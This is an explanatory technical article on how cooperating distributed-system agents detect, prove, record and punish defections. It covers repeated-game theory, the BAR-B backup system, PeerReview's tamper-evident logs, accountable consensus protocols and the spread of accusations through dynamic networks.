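# Monitoring and Accountability Among Autonomous Agents: How Defections Are Recorded, Punished and Paid For

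## Why cooperation among independent agents depends on a record of the past

Game theory and distributed computing both study monitoring and accountability among autonomous agents. These agents answer to different owners, and no authority above them can compel good behaviour. They can still cooperate if each expects the others to notice, remember and punish a breach. An agent may be a person, a firm, or a program that acts for either. Its protocol, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule that determines what it does given everything it has observed. A defection is a failure to do what the cooperative arrangement requires, such as withholding a message, a payment or a contribution.

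For example, Lillibridge, Elnikety and colleagues, in *A Cooperative Internet Backup Scheme*, designed a backup system in which pairs of computers in different places swap equal amounts of disk space, so that each holds part of the other's backup. They estimated that it would cost one to two orders of magnitude less than the commercial services of the time. Because disk space costs money, an owner has a reason to delete the partner's files while still using the partner's disk. Unless the partner checks, they won't find out until they need the files back. Cox and Noble's *Samsara*, another design for shared storage, assumes that users are unlikely to contribute in proportion to what they consume unless something enforces it.

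### One round, and then many

Each owner can be given a score for each of the four possible outcomes. If both keep the other's data, each scores 3. If one deletes while the other keeps, the one who deletes has both a backup and a free disk and scores 5, while the other, who is still storing the cheat's files, scores 0. If both delete, each has a free disk but no backup and scores 1.

| | Partner keeps the data | Partner deletes it |
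|---|---|---|
| Keep the partner's data | 3 | 0 |
| Delete it | 5 | 1 |

Deleting is better whatever the partner does, since it scores 5 rather than 3 or 1 rather than 0. So both delete and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if neither had deleted. This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. In a single round, any payoffs in the same order (temptation above reward, reward above punishment, punishment above the "sucker's" payoff) create the same dilemma.

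Repeated interaction can make cooperation possible, because an agent can base its next move on what happened in the last round. The simplest such protocol is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call "grim". An agent cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. John Nash described this protocol in comments on Flood and Dresher's report.

Whether it works depends on how much the future counts. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the amount by which a payoff shrinks for each round of delay. One can equally read it as the probability that there will be another round, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). An agent that cooperates forever with a permanent retaliator collects

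3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now collects 5 once and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent that defects gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the later losses have a total present value of 2, which equals the gain.

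The threshold calculation assumes that the partner is also a permanent retaliator, so it leaves out the sucker's payoff of 0. This limits its value as a prediction. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that if an agent thinks the partner is equally likely to be a retaliator or an unconditional defector, the same payoffs require δ ≥ 0.6. In Andres's experiments, where each game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round, people cooperated more when they lost less by being exploited, whether or not they could talk beforehand.

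### The folk theorems and their conditions

Permanent retaliation is one of many protocols that can sustain cooperation. Game theorists describe the possibilities in results called folk theorems. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) attributes the name to the theorems' hazy origins. An equilibrium is a set of protocols from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Roughly, a folk theorem proves that sufficiently patient agents can sustain, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to. Cooperation in every round qualifies, as does cooperation in half of the rounds. Mutual defection forever is also an equilibrium. The theorems establish that cooperation is possible but don't show that agents will arrive at it.

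Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, give three conditions for such results in terms that suit networked computers:

- Cooperation must be worth having, so that what an agent receives outweighs what it spends.
- There must be no known last round.
- Agents must learn enough about each other's past conduct to detect and punish any deviation promptly.

If storing a partner's files takes resources worth more to an agent than the backup it gets in return, losing the partner is no punishment, and no amount of monitoring will help.

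The need for an open end comes from an argument called backward induction. Suppose both owners know that the arrangement stops after round 20. Nothing that happens in round 20 can have consequences, so both delete. But then conduct in round 19 makes no difference to round 20, so both delete in round 19 too, and the reasoning runs back to the first round. Rasmusen separates two situations that are easy to confuse. An uncertain end before some fixed date still unravels, because the longest possible remaining future shrinks to nothing. A constant chance of ending in each round does not, because the prospect ahead looks the same however long the game has lasted. (People are less relentless than the argument. In long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

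Textbook derivations usually assume that agents observe defections, and the threshold of 0.5 depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that agents detect each defection with probability m and never discover the rest. Repeating the calculation above then gives a threshold of 1/(1 + m). This is 0.5 if they detect every defection, about 0.91 if they detect one in ten, and 1 if they detect none, in which case no agent is patient enough to cooperate.

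Separately owned machines have no shared record of one another's behaviour, so observation is an engineering problem. An agent knows how its own partners treated it, and learns about everything else from messages that other agents choose to send over whatever links exist. Sending a message uses resources, the only agent available to relay it may be the defector, and an accuser may be lying. Vilaça and Rodrigues complain that most proofs of folk theorems ignore these problems by assuming a monitoring system supplied from outside. More recently, Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, proves a folk theorem for players who see only their neighbours' moves and can talk only to their neighbours. Much of the construction is a messaging protocol designed to get the deviator's name to everyone without letting false accusations be accepted.

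### Who sees what

Game theorists sort these situations by what agents observe. *Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the standard definitions. Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees every action exactly. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same signal, which may be noisy. For example, firms that each choose how much to produce all see one market price, which depends on chance as well as on their output. Private monitoring is the general case, in which each agent has its own signal. For example, when firms cut prices in secret, each sees only its own sales and has to guess why they fell.

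Noise is a problem even when everyone sees the same thing. In the backup scheme, Lillibridge and colleagues point out, a crashed computer looks just like one avoiding a check it would fail. Under permanent retaliation, one such false alarm ends cooperation for good, and one is bound to occur in a long enough relationship. Wolitzky analyzes a game in which two partners earn 2 each if both work and 0 if both shirk. A shared signal comes out good with probability p if both work, and with lower probability q if one shirks. As δ approaches 1, the average payoff under permanent retaliation falls to 0, the same as if they had never cooperated.

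The partners do better with a more tolerant version, in which they only sometimes retaliate after a bad signal. Its best payoff is 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), the highest of any equilibrium in which both partners always act alike. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, that is 1.75. The formula doesn't include the discount factor, so once the partners are patient enough to cooperate at all, only a better signal can raise this payoff.

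In a broader sense, patience and observation do trade off against each other. *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a bound for both public and private monitoring: in any equilibrium, the average gain from a deviation is at most the square root of the product of δ/(1 − δ), the deviation's detectability, and the variance of the agent's payoffs. Detectability measures how far the deviation shifts the odds of the signals that agents see. If detectability is zero, so is the bound, and agents cannot deter any profitable deviation, however much they care about the future.

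Private monitoring creates a stranger problem, which the same lecture illustrates with a two-round example. In round one, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. In round two, each picks "good" or "bad". Each gets 3 if both pick good, 1 if both pick bad, and nothing if their picks differ. The natural protocol is to cooperate in round one, then pick good if the partner cooperated and bad if it defected. This works with perfect monitoring, because an agent that defects gains 1 in round one but loses 2 in round two.

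Suppose now that each agent has its own slightly unreliable signal, with errors independent of the other's. If the protocol is an equilibrium, an agent that cooperates and then sees a signal of defection must conclude that the signal is an error, because its partner cooperated too. The partner has probably seen nothing wrong and is about to pick good, so the agent's best reply is to ignore the signal and pick good as well. But if agents ignore signals of defection, defection in round one goes unpunished and the protocol fails. In this example, however rare the errors, both agents defect in round one of every equilibrium in which each agent's choice is strictly its best.

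Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of cooperating under private monitoring to the players' lack of shared information. Theorists have found that agents can get around this by randomising their actions, so that a bad signal becomes real evidence about what the partner did, or by publicly announcing what they saw. Announcements give them a shared record to act on, provided that they have reason to report truthfully.

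### Threats that an agent would carry out

Detecting a defection deters nobody unless the agent that detects it will act on it. Nash equilibrium, the simplest equilibrium concept, does not guarantee this. It requires each protocol to be a best reply to the others only in the course of play that actually occurs, so it can include a threat that would be foolish to carry out, provided no one ever has to. The usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires each protocol to remain a best reply after every possible history, including those in which an agent has already defected.

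Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, fails this test. If one of two such agents defects once and then returns to the protocol, each agent alternates between scoring 5 and 0. The alternation is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the defector, against 3/(1 − δ) for continued cooperation, so the threat of retaliation deters it only if δ ≥ 2/3. The victim then faces the same choice, because retaliating starts an alternation that begins with its own 5, while overlooking the defection restores 3 a round. Retaliating is therefore at least as good for the victim only if δ ≤ 2/3. Except at exactly 2/3, agents patient enough to be deterred by the threat would do better not to carry it out.

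Permanent retaliation is a credible threat. Once both agents expect defection forever, an agent scores 0 by cooperating alone and 1 by defecting, so neither has a reason to resume cooperating. The threat is especially easy to believe in the backup case, because an owner who deletes a cheat's files gets disk space back. Other punishments leave the punisher worse off, so the protocol has to make punishing worthwhile. Benso does this with a reward phase after the punishment, which rewards players for having followed the protocol.

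### Agents that are broken, selfish or dutiful

All of this assumes that agents respond to incentives. Real machines also crash, run buggy software and are compromised by attackers. Computer scientists have long handled such failures with Byzantine fault tolerance, which treats every machine that departs from the protocol as faulty and makes no assumptions about what a faulty machine might do. It guarantees correct service as long as the number of faulty machines stays below a limit, typically a third of the total.

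Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, explain why a guarantee that holds only while fewer than a third of the machines misbehave breaks down when the machines have different owners. One of the groups they had in mind was 500 students in a dormitory backing up each other's computers. If deleting a neighbour's files saves disk space, all 500 have a motive to do it, and nothing keeps the number who do below a third. Treating everyone as selfish also fails, because a single broken machine that doesn't respond to rewards and penalties can disrupt a system that relies on them.

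Their model therefore has three classes of agent. Byzantine agents may do anything, whether or not it benefits them. Altruistic agents always follow the protocol. Rational agents deviate only when doing so benefits them. The model is called BAR, after the initials of the three classes. In BAR-B, the backup system that Aiyer and colleagues built on the model, at most (n − 2)/3 of n machines may be Byzantine, or 3 in a group of 11. The others may all be rational, since the design does not require any altruistic agents.

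The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. A trusted authority decides who may join and ties each member to one cryptographic identity, so a cheat cannot return under a new name. Rational agents do not collude, and any that do count toward the limit on Byzantine agents. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that a rational agent follows the protocol when deviating would leave it no better off, on the grounds that deviating takes effort.

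### From a defection to its consequences

A mechanism that makes defection costly has to complete a chain of steps, and a defector can escape at any of them.

1. Some agent detects the defection, and preferably can prove it. In BAR-B, a machine that accepts a file signs a receipt. If it later signs an answer containing the wrong data, the two messages together are a proof of misbehaviour: they convict the machine by themselves, and nobody has to trust the accuser. Silence is harder to prove, because an outsider cannot tell a machine that refused to answer from an accuser that never asked.
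2. Somebody keeps a record, meaning whatever the agent's partners, witnesses or a shared register store about its past conduct. Storage costs money here as well, and rational agents will leave a system whose bookkeeping costs more than its service is worth.
3. The news travels. An accusation, which is a report that a named agent defected in a named round, has to reach someone who will deal with the defector later and is in a position to act.
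4. That agent imposes a cost, by refusing service or by doing some more active harm, and has reason to go through with it.
5. The others readmit the defector or exclude it. BAR-B evicts a machine once there is proof against it, but for mere lateness it demands a penance, a costly message that the late machine must send before the others go on dealing with it. Leaving a way back also protects honest owners whose machines have crashed. Lillibridge and colleagues suggested two weeks' grace before partners discard a silent machine's data, long enough to cover a disk that fails just as its owner leaves on holiday. They also saw how a cheat would use it: join, pretend to crash, enjoy two weeks of free backup, and move on to new partners just before the time runs out.

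## Detecting a defection and proving it to others

An agent that notices a defection usually has to convince others who did not see it, and how hard that is depends on what the defector did. In designing the BAR-B backup system, Aiyer and colleagues distinguished three kinds of misconduct: a machine may sign messages that contradict each other, fail to send a message it owes, or choose an option that the protocol allows but that is meant for other circumstances. Only the contradictory messages prove misconduct by themselves.

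### A signed promise and a signed wrong answer

Proofs of misbehaviour rely on two cryptographic tools. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. BAR-B combines them as follows.

1. The owner sends a piece of an encrypted backup to another machine, the storer, with a description that includes the piece's hash, its size and the time.
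2. The storer signs a receipt containing this description, and the owner keeps it.
3. When the owner wants the piece back, it sends a request with the receipt enclosed.
4. The storer replies with a signed message containing some data.
5. The owner computes the hash of the data. If it differs from the hash in the receipt, the owner can show both signed messages to anyone.

A third party only has to check two signatures and recompute one hash. The storer has three legitimate reasons for not returning the data: the 30-day lease has run out, the owner has since replaced the piece, or the storer is recovering from a crash. It has to prove whichever reason it gives, and any other signed reply counts as a confession.

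*As easy as ABC*, by Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, gives a general definition of a proof of misbehaviour, which it calls a "proof of culpability". It is a set of messages signed by one agent that the agent could not have sent together in any run of the protocol in which it behaved correctly. Without unforgeable signatures, an accuser could make up the evidence. Silence and laziness are harder to prove under this definition, because a silent agent has signed nothing incriminating and a lazy one has signed only messages that an honest agent might have sent.

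### One agent's word against another's

When machine A complains that machine B did not answer a request, outsiders cannot tell whether B refused, A never asked, or the network lost a message. If the others punish B on A's word, any agent can get rid of a rival by complaining, but if they never punish, agents can ignore requests without consequence.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vigil*, prove that no protocol can always show outsiders who is at fault when some machines accuse another of ignoring them. They assume that each machine can observe only its own links and that at most f machines are Byzantine. Suppose a Byzantine machine ignores a group of honest ones. If the group and the Byzantine machine's accomplices together number no more than f, there is a second possible run in which that machine is honest and the group's members falsely deny that they heard from it. Everyone else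 observes exactly the same things in both runs, so no protocol can tell outsiders which one happened.

Laziness can also be hard to prove. Aiyer and colleagues describe an agreement protocol in which a machine should normally pass on a signed copy of a request, but may send a signed timeout message if the request never arrived. Without this exception, one lost message could halt the whole group. But a selfish machine can claim a timeout every time, and nobody can prove that it had received the request.

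### How BAR-B makes silence and laziness unprofitable

The lowest level of BAR-B is designed so that rational agents gain nothing from either kind of misconduct, and it does not try to prove that misconduct occurred. This level is a replicated state machine, in which every member runs the same program and agrees on the order of commands, so that the group behaves like one reliable computer. In each round one member, the sender, proposes a command.

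Aiyer and colleagues begin by limiting the machines' choices. In many agreement protocols, if the sender is slow, a new leader takes over and can propose its own command, which gives it a motive to declare the sender late. In BAR-B, a replacement leader can only complete the sender's proposal or record that the sender timed out. Members take turns as sender, and a member must have taken part in every past step before it can propose anything. Communication therefore follows a fixed pattern, and each machine knows which message it should get next from every other.

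Machines enforce the pattern with message queues. For each peer, a machine keeps a queue of outgoing messages, with a gap for each message it expects from that peer. Each gap has a test for whether a message is acceptable. Until an acceptable message arrives, the machine sends nothing queued after the gap and ignores anything else the peer sends. Nobody has to judge who is at fault, because each machine only withholds its own cooperation.

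A sender that loses the cooperation of a single peer can lose its turn. In a group of 11 with up to 3 Byzantine members, the sender needs responses from n − f − 1 = 7 of the other 10 to complete its proposal. If 3 Byzantine members refuse, exactly 7 peers are left, and a sender that has skipped even one of those gets only 6 responses. Whether this deters an agent from skipping peers depends on how it thinks about risk. BAR-B assumes that a rational agent plans for the worst the Byzantine members could do, and that it values the backup far more than the effort of sending a few messages. An agent that thought Byzantine members were rare might decide to skip a peer now and then.

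A queue can force a machine to send a message but cannot always ensure that the message is correct. After a timeout, a machine that has received the sender's command should pass it on, but the command may be long, and the machine could send less by claiming that none arrived. BAR-B therefore pads the "sender timed out" message to the length of the longest possible command. Similarly, a machine reporting which members are up to date sends one bit for each member instead of a list of names, so it saves nothing by leaving some out. Such lies are still undetectable, but a rational agent has no reason to tell them because they save no bandwidth. Padding cannot stop a machine from stalling in the hope of not having to send a message at all, so BAR-B uses penance to deter stalling.

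### A witness for requests that go unanswered

Storage requests get stronger protection, because the state machine can serve as a witness to them.

1. A submits its request to the state machine, naming B as the recipient. Every member now has a copy, so there is no dispute about whether A asked.
2. B submits a signed response, which the witness passes to A.
3. If B misses the deadline, A asks the other members to certify this. Signatures from f + 1 of them make up a valid certificate of non-response, since at least one of those members is not Byzantine.
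4. A must acknowledge the outcome before it can reuse that slot for another request.

With the certificate, a machine's failure to answer counts as proof of misbehaviour. This works only because BAR-B assumes that any honest machine can answer within the deadline, which was a week in the prototype. The members also have to agree on when the deadline has passed. Each proposal carries a timestamp, and the group uses the median of the timestamps in the last f + 1 decisions as its official time, unless that would move the time backwards.

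Sending everything through the witness uses a lot of bandwidth, because each request goes to every member and a backup request contains the data. BAR-B therefore has a fast path, in which A gives the witness only a short summary of its request and then deals with B directly. If B does not answer, A sends the full request through the witness, where answering takes more of B's resources. The threat is credible because A cannot use the slot again until it either sends the full request or shows that B has answered. Even so, the prototype's state machine handled only about 15 requests a second, and Aiyer and colleagues recommend splitting large systems into groups of 10 to 30 machines.

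The witness also makes sure that members audit each other, since each would prefer to leave the auditing to the rest. Every member must regularly compare other machines' signed lists of what they have stored and where, and submit the results. A mismatch shows that a machine has used more than its quota or has hidden a record. The audits compare only records, not the files themselves, so if a storer deletes a file, nobody finds out until the owner asks for it.

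### Why f + 1 accusers

The witness cannot vouch for the messages that keep the state machine itself running. If a peer has owed a machine such a message for more than a week, the machine adds the peer to a list of suspects, discards the messages it was holding for that peer and stops dealing with it. The machine publishes this list the next time it is the sender. Once f + 1 different senders have named the same peer, all the other machines treat that peer as faulty too.

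If f accusations were enough, the Byzantine members could convict anyone. With f + 1, at least one accuser is not Byzantine, and it has accused the peer only after a week of silence. A higher threshold would protect honest machines better, but it would also let a selfish machine neglect several peers without risking conviction. With f + 1, neglecting even one peer risks conviction, because that peer and the f Byzantine members are enough to convict. Since the queues are no longer the only deterrent, the group needs responses from only (n + f)/2 members, rounded up, instead of n − f − 1. In a group of 23 with f = 3, it needs 13 responses instead of 19, so it can keep going with more of its machines offline.

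The margin for error is thin, though, because if all the Byzantine members accuse an innocent machine, one mistaken accusation from an honest member is enough to convict it. Cheng and colleagues tested an f + 1 threshold in a system whose machines judge each other over short rounds. When the network lost 2 per cent of messages, this threshold led to false accusations against 91.2 per cent of honest machines, compared with 0.002 per cent under a threshold of more than half the members. BAR-B's week-long deadline makes such mistakes much less likely, but it also lets a machine stay silent for days before anyone accuses it.

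### Logs that reveal tampering

BAR-B's storage messages are designed so that a wrong answer would be incriminating. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) aims for the same result with any program, without special messages for each. Each machine logs everything it sends and receives, and a few other machines, called its witnesses, check the log by running the program again. The program must therefore be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

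The log is a hash chain. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ and some content cₖ, and its hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the items end to end. Altering an old entry changes every later hash. When a machine signs the pair (sₖ, hₖ), it therefore commits itself to entry k and to everything before it. PeerReview calls such a signed pair an authenticator. The checking then works as follows.

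1. A machine that sends a message logs it first and attaches an authenticator. The receiver logs the message too, and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own. Each now has evidence that the other has recorded the exchange.
2. Both pass the authenticators they receive to the other machine's witnesses, who check that they all fit into a single chain. Otherwise a cheat could keep two logs. For example, a server with 10 units of storage could promise 8 to one client and 5 to another, and show each client a log in which its own request was the only one.
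3. The witnesses load a saved state of the program, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference is proof of a fault.
4. If a machine does not hand over its log or acknowledge a message, the witnesses send it a challenge. They mark it as suspected until it responds.
5. Other machines fetch the evidence and the open challenges from the witnesses, so that in the end all honest machines reach the same verdict.

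In PeerReview, a machine is exposed when there is proof against it and suspected when it has failed to answer. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that an honest machine is never exposed and never stays suspected forever. A machine that never acknowledges a message ends up suspected by every honest machine. If a breach of the protocol affects an honest machine, even indirectly, at least one of the machines that took part is eventually exposed or permanently suspected. There is no time limit on this, so PeerReview needs synchronised clocks only for deciding when to delete old log entries, and rough synchronisation is enough.

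Researchers disagree about how much a suspicion is worth. In *Polygraph*, Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli object that auditors depend on the culprit's answers, so a guilty machine can refuse to hand over its log and remain only a suspect. In *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, Civit, Collins and colleagues go further and say PeerReview produces no evidence that outsiders can verify. That is too strong, because if a machine hands over an incriminating log, anyone can verify the proof of its guilt. But the objection holds for machines that don't answer, and it matters most where the penalty requires proof, as when a blockchain confiscates a deposit.

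Suspicion is enough if the penalty is a refusal to deal. Haeberlen and colleagues showed this with a video stream that 100 clients relayed to one another. Without PeerReview, a client could receive the whole stream and forward none of it, but with PeerReview such a client was cut off. A client that forwarded content only when its witnesses challenged it still got most of the stream, but it sent more traffic than if it had cooperated.

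PeerReview cannot detect some misconduct. A log can prove that a weather station reported a gale, but not that there was one. Two faulty machines can conceal an incriminating message between them if it has no effect that an honest machine can observe. PeerReview also does not catch agents that exploit a loose rule. If a storage system lets its users choose how much space to contribute, and zero is a valid choice, a user who contributes nothing has not broken a rule.

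PeerReview also needs at least one honest machine among each machine and its witnesses, and it gives the witnesses no particular reason to do their work. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) addresses this lack of incentive and aims to provide accountability when the machines themselves are selfish. BAR-B addresses it by requiring regular audit results.

### What the logs cost

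Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead on 2007 hardware. Signing and checking messages raised the time for the simplest request to a file server from about 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds. The added delay is noticeable within one building but not across the Internet. With two witnesses for each server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests because it also had to replay the work of two others, though it could postpone the replays to quiet periods. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and a year's log took up about 125 gigabytes.

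The number of witnesses limits how far the system can grow. If up to 10 per cent of 10,000 machines may be faulty, certain detection requires 1,000 witnesses for each machine, since any smaller set might consist entirely of faulty ones. Far fewer are needed if a tiny risk of missing a fault is acceptable. If each machine has 10 witnesses chosen at random, the chance that all 10 are faulty is 0.1¹⁰, and the chance of this happening to any of the 10,000 machines is about one in a million. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could grow to about 130 machines on home broadband with certain detection, and to more than 10,000 with small random sets of witnesses and random sampling of the authenticators.

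### Naming the culprits when a group is split

In a consensus protocol, a group of machines must agree on one value, such as the next block of transactions in a shared ledger. If a third or more of the members are Byzantine, they can lead two honest machines to different decisions, which in a payment system lets them spend the same money twice. Accountable consensus guarantees that the honest machines can later prove which members were responsible, though it cannot prevent the disagreement.

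In a group of 100 machines, each machine needs 67 signed votes for a block before it decides on that block. Suppose one machine holds 67 votes for block X and another holds 67 votes for block Y, all from the same round. That makes 134 votes from 100 machines, so at least 34 of them voted for both blocks, which an honest machine never does. The two sets of signed votes are the whole proof, and anyone can identify the defectors by finding the names that appear in both.

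The two machines may decide many rounds apart, which makes it hard to ensure that both bundles exist and reach honest machines. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli solved this problem in Polygraph, the first accountable consensus protocol. After the opening rounds, a machine that proposes a value must justify it with a bundle of signed votes from an earlier round, and honest machines discard proposals that lack one. When a machine decides, it sends everyone the votes behind its decision. Any honest machine that later decides differently must already have received a bundle that conflicts with those votes.

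They also proved that no protocol can do much better. None can guarantee evidence before the disagreement has happened. None can guarantee to expose more than about a third of the members, because a third is enough to cause a split and any further attackers can keep quiet. If the attackers only want to stop the group from deciding, they can all keep quiet, and Polygraph will expose nobody.

These attached votes take up bandwidth. Polygraph sends on the order of κn⁴ bits to reach a decision, where n is the number of members and κ reflects the length of a signature, while the protocol it builds on needs about n³. Doubling the membership therefore multiplies Polygraph's traffic by 16. Attaching histories to the classic protocols would take even more bits, on the order of κ²n⁵ or more. The extra traffic was manageable in a test with 80 machines on several continents, which still processed over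 10,000 transactions a second.

The ABC method in *As easy as ABC* is much simpler. The group first runs any ordinary consensus protocol. Each machine then signs and broadcasts a confirmation of the result, and treats the result as final only when it has matching confirmations from n − t₀ of the n machines, where t₀ is the number of faults the protocol tolerates. Attackers can split the group only by signing conflicting confirmations, so only this step needs checking. This adds two rounds of messages and about n² bits. If a split occurs, the machines exchange about n³ messages to identify the culprits, and Civit, Gilbert and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of n³.

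Even n² is too much for a network with a million members. In ABC++, the recent scalable version by Civit, Collins and colleagues, only a randomly chosen committee signs confirmations. Each machine uses its own key to run a private lottery for a place on the committee, and can prove that it won. In their worked example, the committee has about 1,582 members, and almost certainly fewer than 1,900. A decision needs 1,000 signatures, so two conflicting sets of signatures would almost certainly have more than 100 signers in common. A laptop took 49 milliseconds to check 1,000 signatures. Machines pass these sets of signatures to a few random neighbours and do not forward a second set for the same value, which keeps the added traffic below n².

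The drawback of this saving is that the proof can identify only committee members. In the worked example, it is guaranteed to identify about 100 culprits, even in a network of a million machines, where the earlier methods would identify over 333,000. If the penalty falls only on the machines identified in the proof, an attacker who controls hundreds of thousands of machines loses very little. ABC++ also assumes that an attacker cannot take over a machine in the short time between when it receives a certificate and when it passes the certificate on.

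### Convicting a machine for its silence

A stalled consensus group has no conflicting votes to examine. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is still possible to prove who caused the stall, but only if attackers control less than half of the machines and the network delivers messages late less than half of the time. Proving contradictions is possible under looser conditions, with no such limit on delays and even if all but two of the machines are Byzantine.

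The group first needs a deadline, since without one a missing decision might still be on its way. When a round ends with no progress, each machine signs a statement naming the members it blames. Honest machines blame one another only when the network was late, so a majority can blame an honest machine only in late rounds. Late rounds are in the minority, so a machine that a majority blames in more than half of the rounds must be guilty. Guilty machines can sometimes escape this rule by spreading the blame around. The full method prevents this by first discarding rounds in which the pattern of blame does not sufficiently match that of other rounds.

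The number of culprits the method can identify depends on how often the network is late. Suppose a group of 300 machines must handle up to 140 attackers. By Lewis-Pye and colleagues' formula, the method identifies about 100 of them if messages always arrive on time, about 60 if the network is late a third of the time, and about 20 as that share approaches a half. The method need not slow the group down. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of designs based on the consensus protocol Tendermint, machines don't wait for the method's extra votes, which serve only to detect stalls and identify who caused them.

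Attackers can still try to ignore a few machines while treating the rest properly. Cheng and colleagues designed Vigil for this case. After each vote, every machine publishes a signed list of the machines whose votes it received. Machines may have to produce the votes they claim to have, and others forward votes that somebody is missing. A majority ends up accusing any machine that ignores more than a set number of honest peers. In their example of 31 machines, of which at most f = 8 are Byzantine, each attacker can ignore 10 honest peers without being convicted, but not 11. The best possible setting would lower this limit to f, and their impossibility proof rules out anything lower. Attackers that stay within the limit can continue forever, leaving the honest machines with the extra work of forwarding the missing votes.

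All these methods need signatures, and keys that belong to known members. Their assumptions about timing and the other members differ more.

| Method | Timing | Members |
|---|---|---|
| BAR-B's witness and suspect lists | A shared clock; every honest machine can answer within a week | A trusted authority admits them; at most (n − 2)/3 are Byzantine or colluding |
| PeerReview | Messages arrive eventually | At least one honest machine among each machine and its witnesses |
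| Polygraph and ABC | Messages arrive eventually | A fixed list; any number may be Byzantine |
| ABC++ | Messages arrive eventually | A fixed list with keys registered in advance; some fixed share, such as 1 per cent, stays honest |
| Lewis-Pye and colleagues' method | A known limit on delays, which holds more than half of the time | A fixed list; more than half are honest |
| Vigil | A known limit on delays | A fixed list; fewer than a third are Byzantine |

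## How reports reach an agent who can punish

A proof of misbehaviour deters nobody if only the victim has it. In *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, Vilaça and Rodrigues identify which networks can carry a report of the misbehaviour to an agent who can punish the defector.

In each round of their model, some pairs of agents are linked, and the links can change completely between rounds, as they do among moving wireless devices. Linked agents exchange values, such as pieces of a file, together with any reports the protocol requires. Sending lowers an agent's payoff by 1, receiving lowers it by α, and the partner's value raises it by β, which is more than 1 + α. Both partners choose at the same time, and no other agent sees what they do. Each agent knows the total number of agents and its own neighbours in the current round.

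An imaginary adversary fixes all the links before the first round. Agents therefore cannot choose whom they meet, so a defector cannot escape its accusers or seek out new victims. Agents know which networks the adversary might have picked but not how likely each one is. Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore use a strict definition of equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating, after any history, in any of the possible networks.

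### Punishment opportunities

Suppose A defects against B in round 1, B meets C in round 2, and C meets A in round 3. The round 3 meeting is a punishment opportunity, meaning a later meeting between the defector and an agent who has heard of the defection through a path the defector cannot block. If C instead meets A in round 2 and B in round 3, C hears of the defection too late and has to wait until it meets A again. If B's only route to C runs through A, C never hears of the defection, because A will not pass on an accusation against itself. B can also punish A if they meet again.

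A network allows timely punishments if an opportunity to punish follows every exchange within some fixed number of rounds. Vilaça and Rodrigues say a protocol enforces accountability if agents cooperate until somebody deviates and nobody gains by deviating. They prove that no protocol can do this in a network that doesn't allow timely punishments.

The proof relies on what they call an evasive strategy. A defects against B once, and from then on treats everyone else exactly as it would have if it had cooperated, including in the reports it passes on. Until B's news finds a way around A, the agents that A meets see nothing unusual and go on cooperating. A has saved at least 1, the cost of a message, and any punishment is at least ρ rounds away. If y is the largest payoff difference in one interaction and there are n agents, the present value of everything A can lose is at most

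δ^ρ · y · n/(1 − δ).

When this is below 1, A gains by defecting. With δ = 0.9, y = 2 and n = 5, the formula becomes 100 × 0.9^ρ, which first falls below 1 at ρ = 44. If the news takes 44 rounds, the other agents could punish A in every round after that and A would still gain overall. More patient agents gain only if the delay is longer, but at δ = 0.99 a delay of 688 rounds is enough. So if a network puts no limit on the delay, some exchange in it will let an agent gain by defecting, however patient the agents are.

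Much shorter delays already make cooperation harder. In the backup owners' prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains 2, each round of punishment costs 2, and the threshold for δ is 0.5. Now suppose that an agent meets a different partner each round and that the news takes four rounds longer to get around. An agent that defects once and then cooperates until the news arrives is deterred only if

2 ≤ 2δ⁵/(1 − δ), or δ + δ⁵ ≥ 1,

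which raises the threshold to about 0.755. An agent with four more uninformed partners ahead of it might not stop at one defection, though. If it defects against all five, it gains 2 in each of five rounds, and deterring it requires δ⁵ ≥ ½, or a δ of about 0.87.

Vilaça and Rodrigues expect some file-sharing networks to fail the condition. Users trade often with people who share their tastes and only occasionally with others. If a user cheats one of these occasional partners, the victim may have no way to warn the cheat's regular partners in time.

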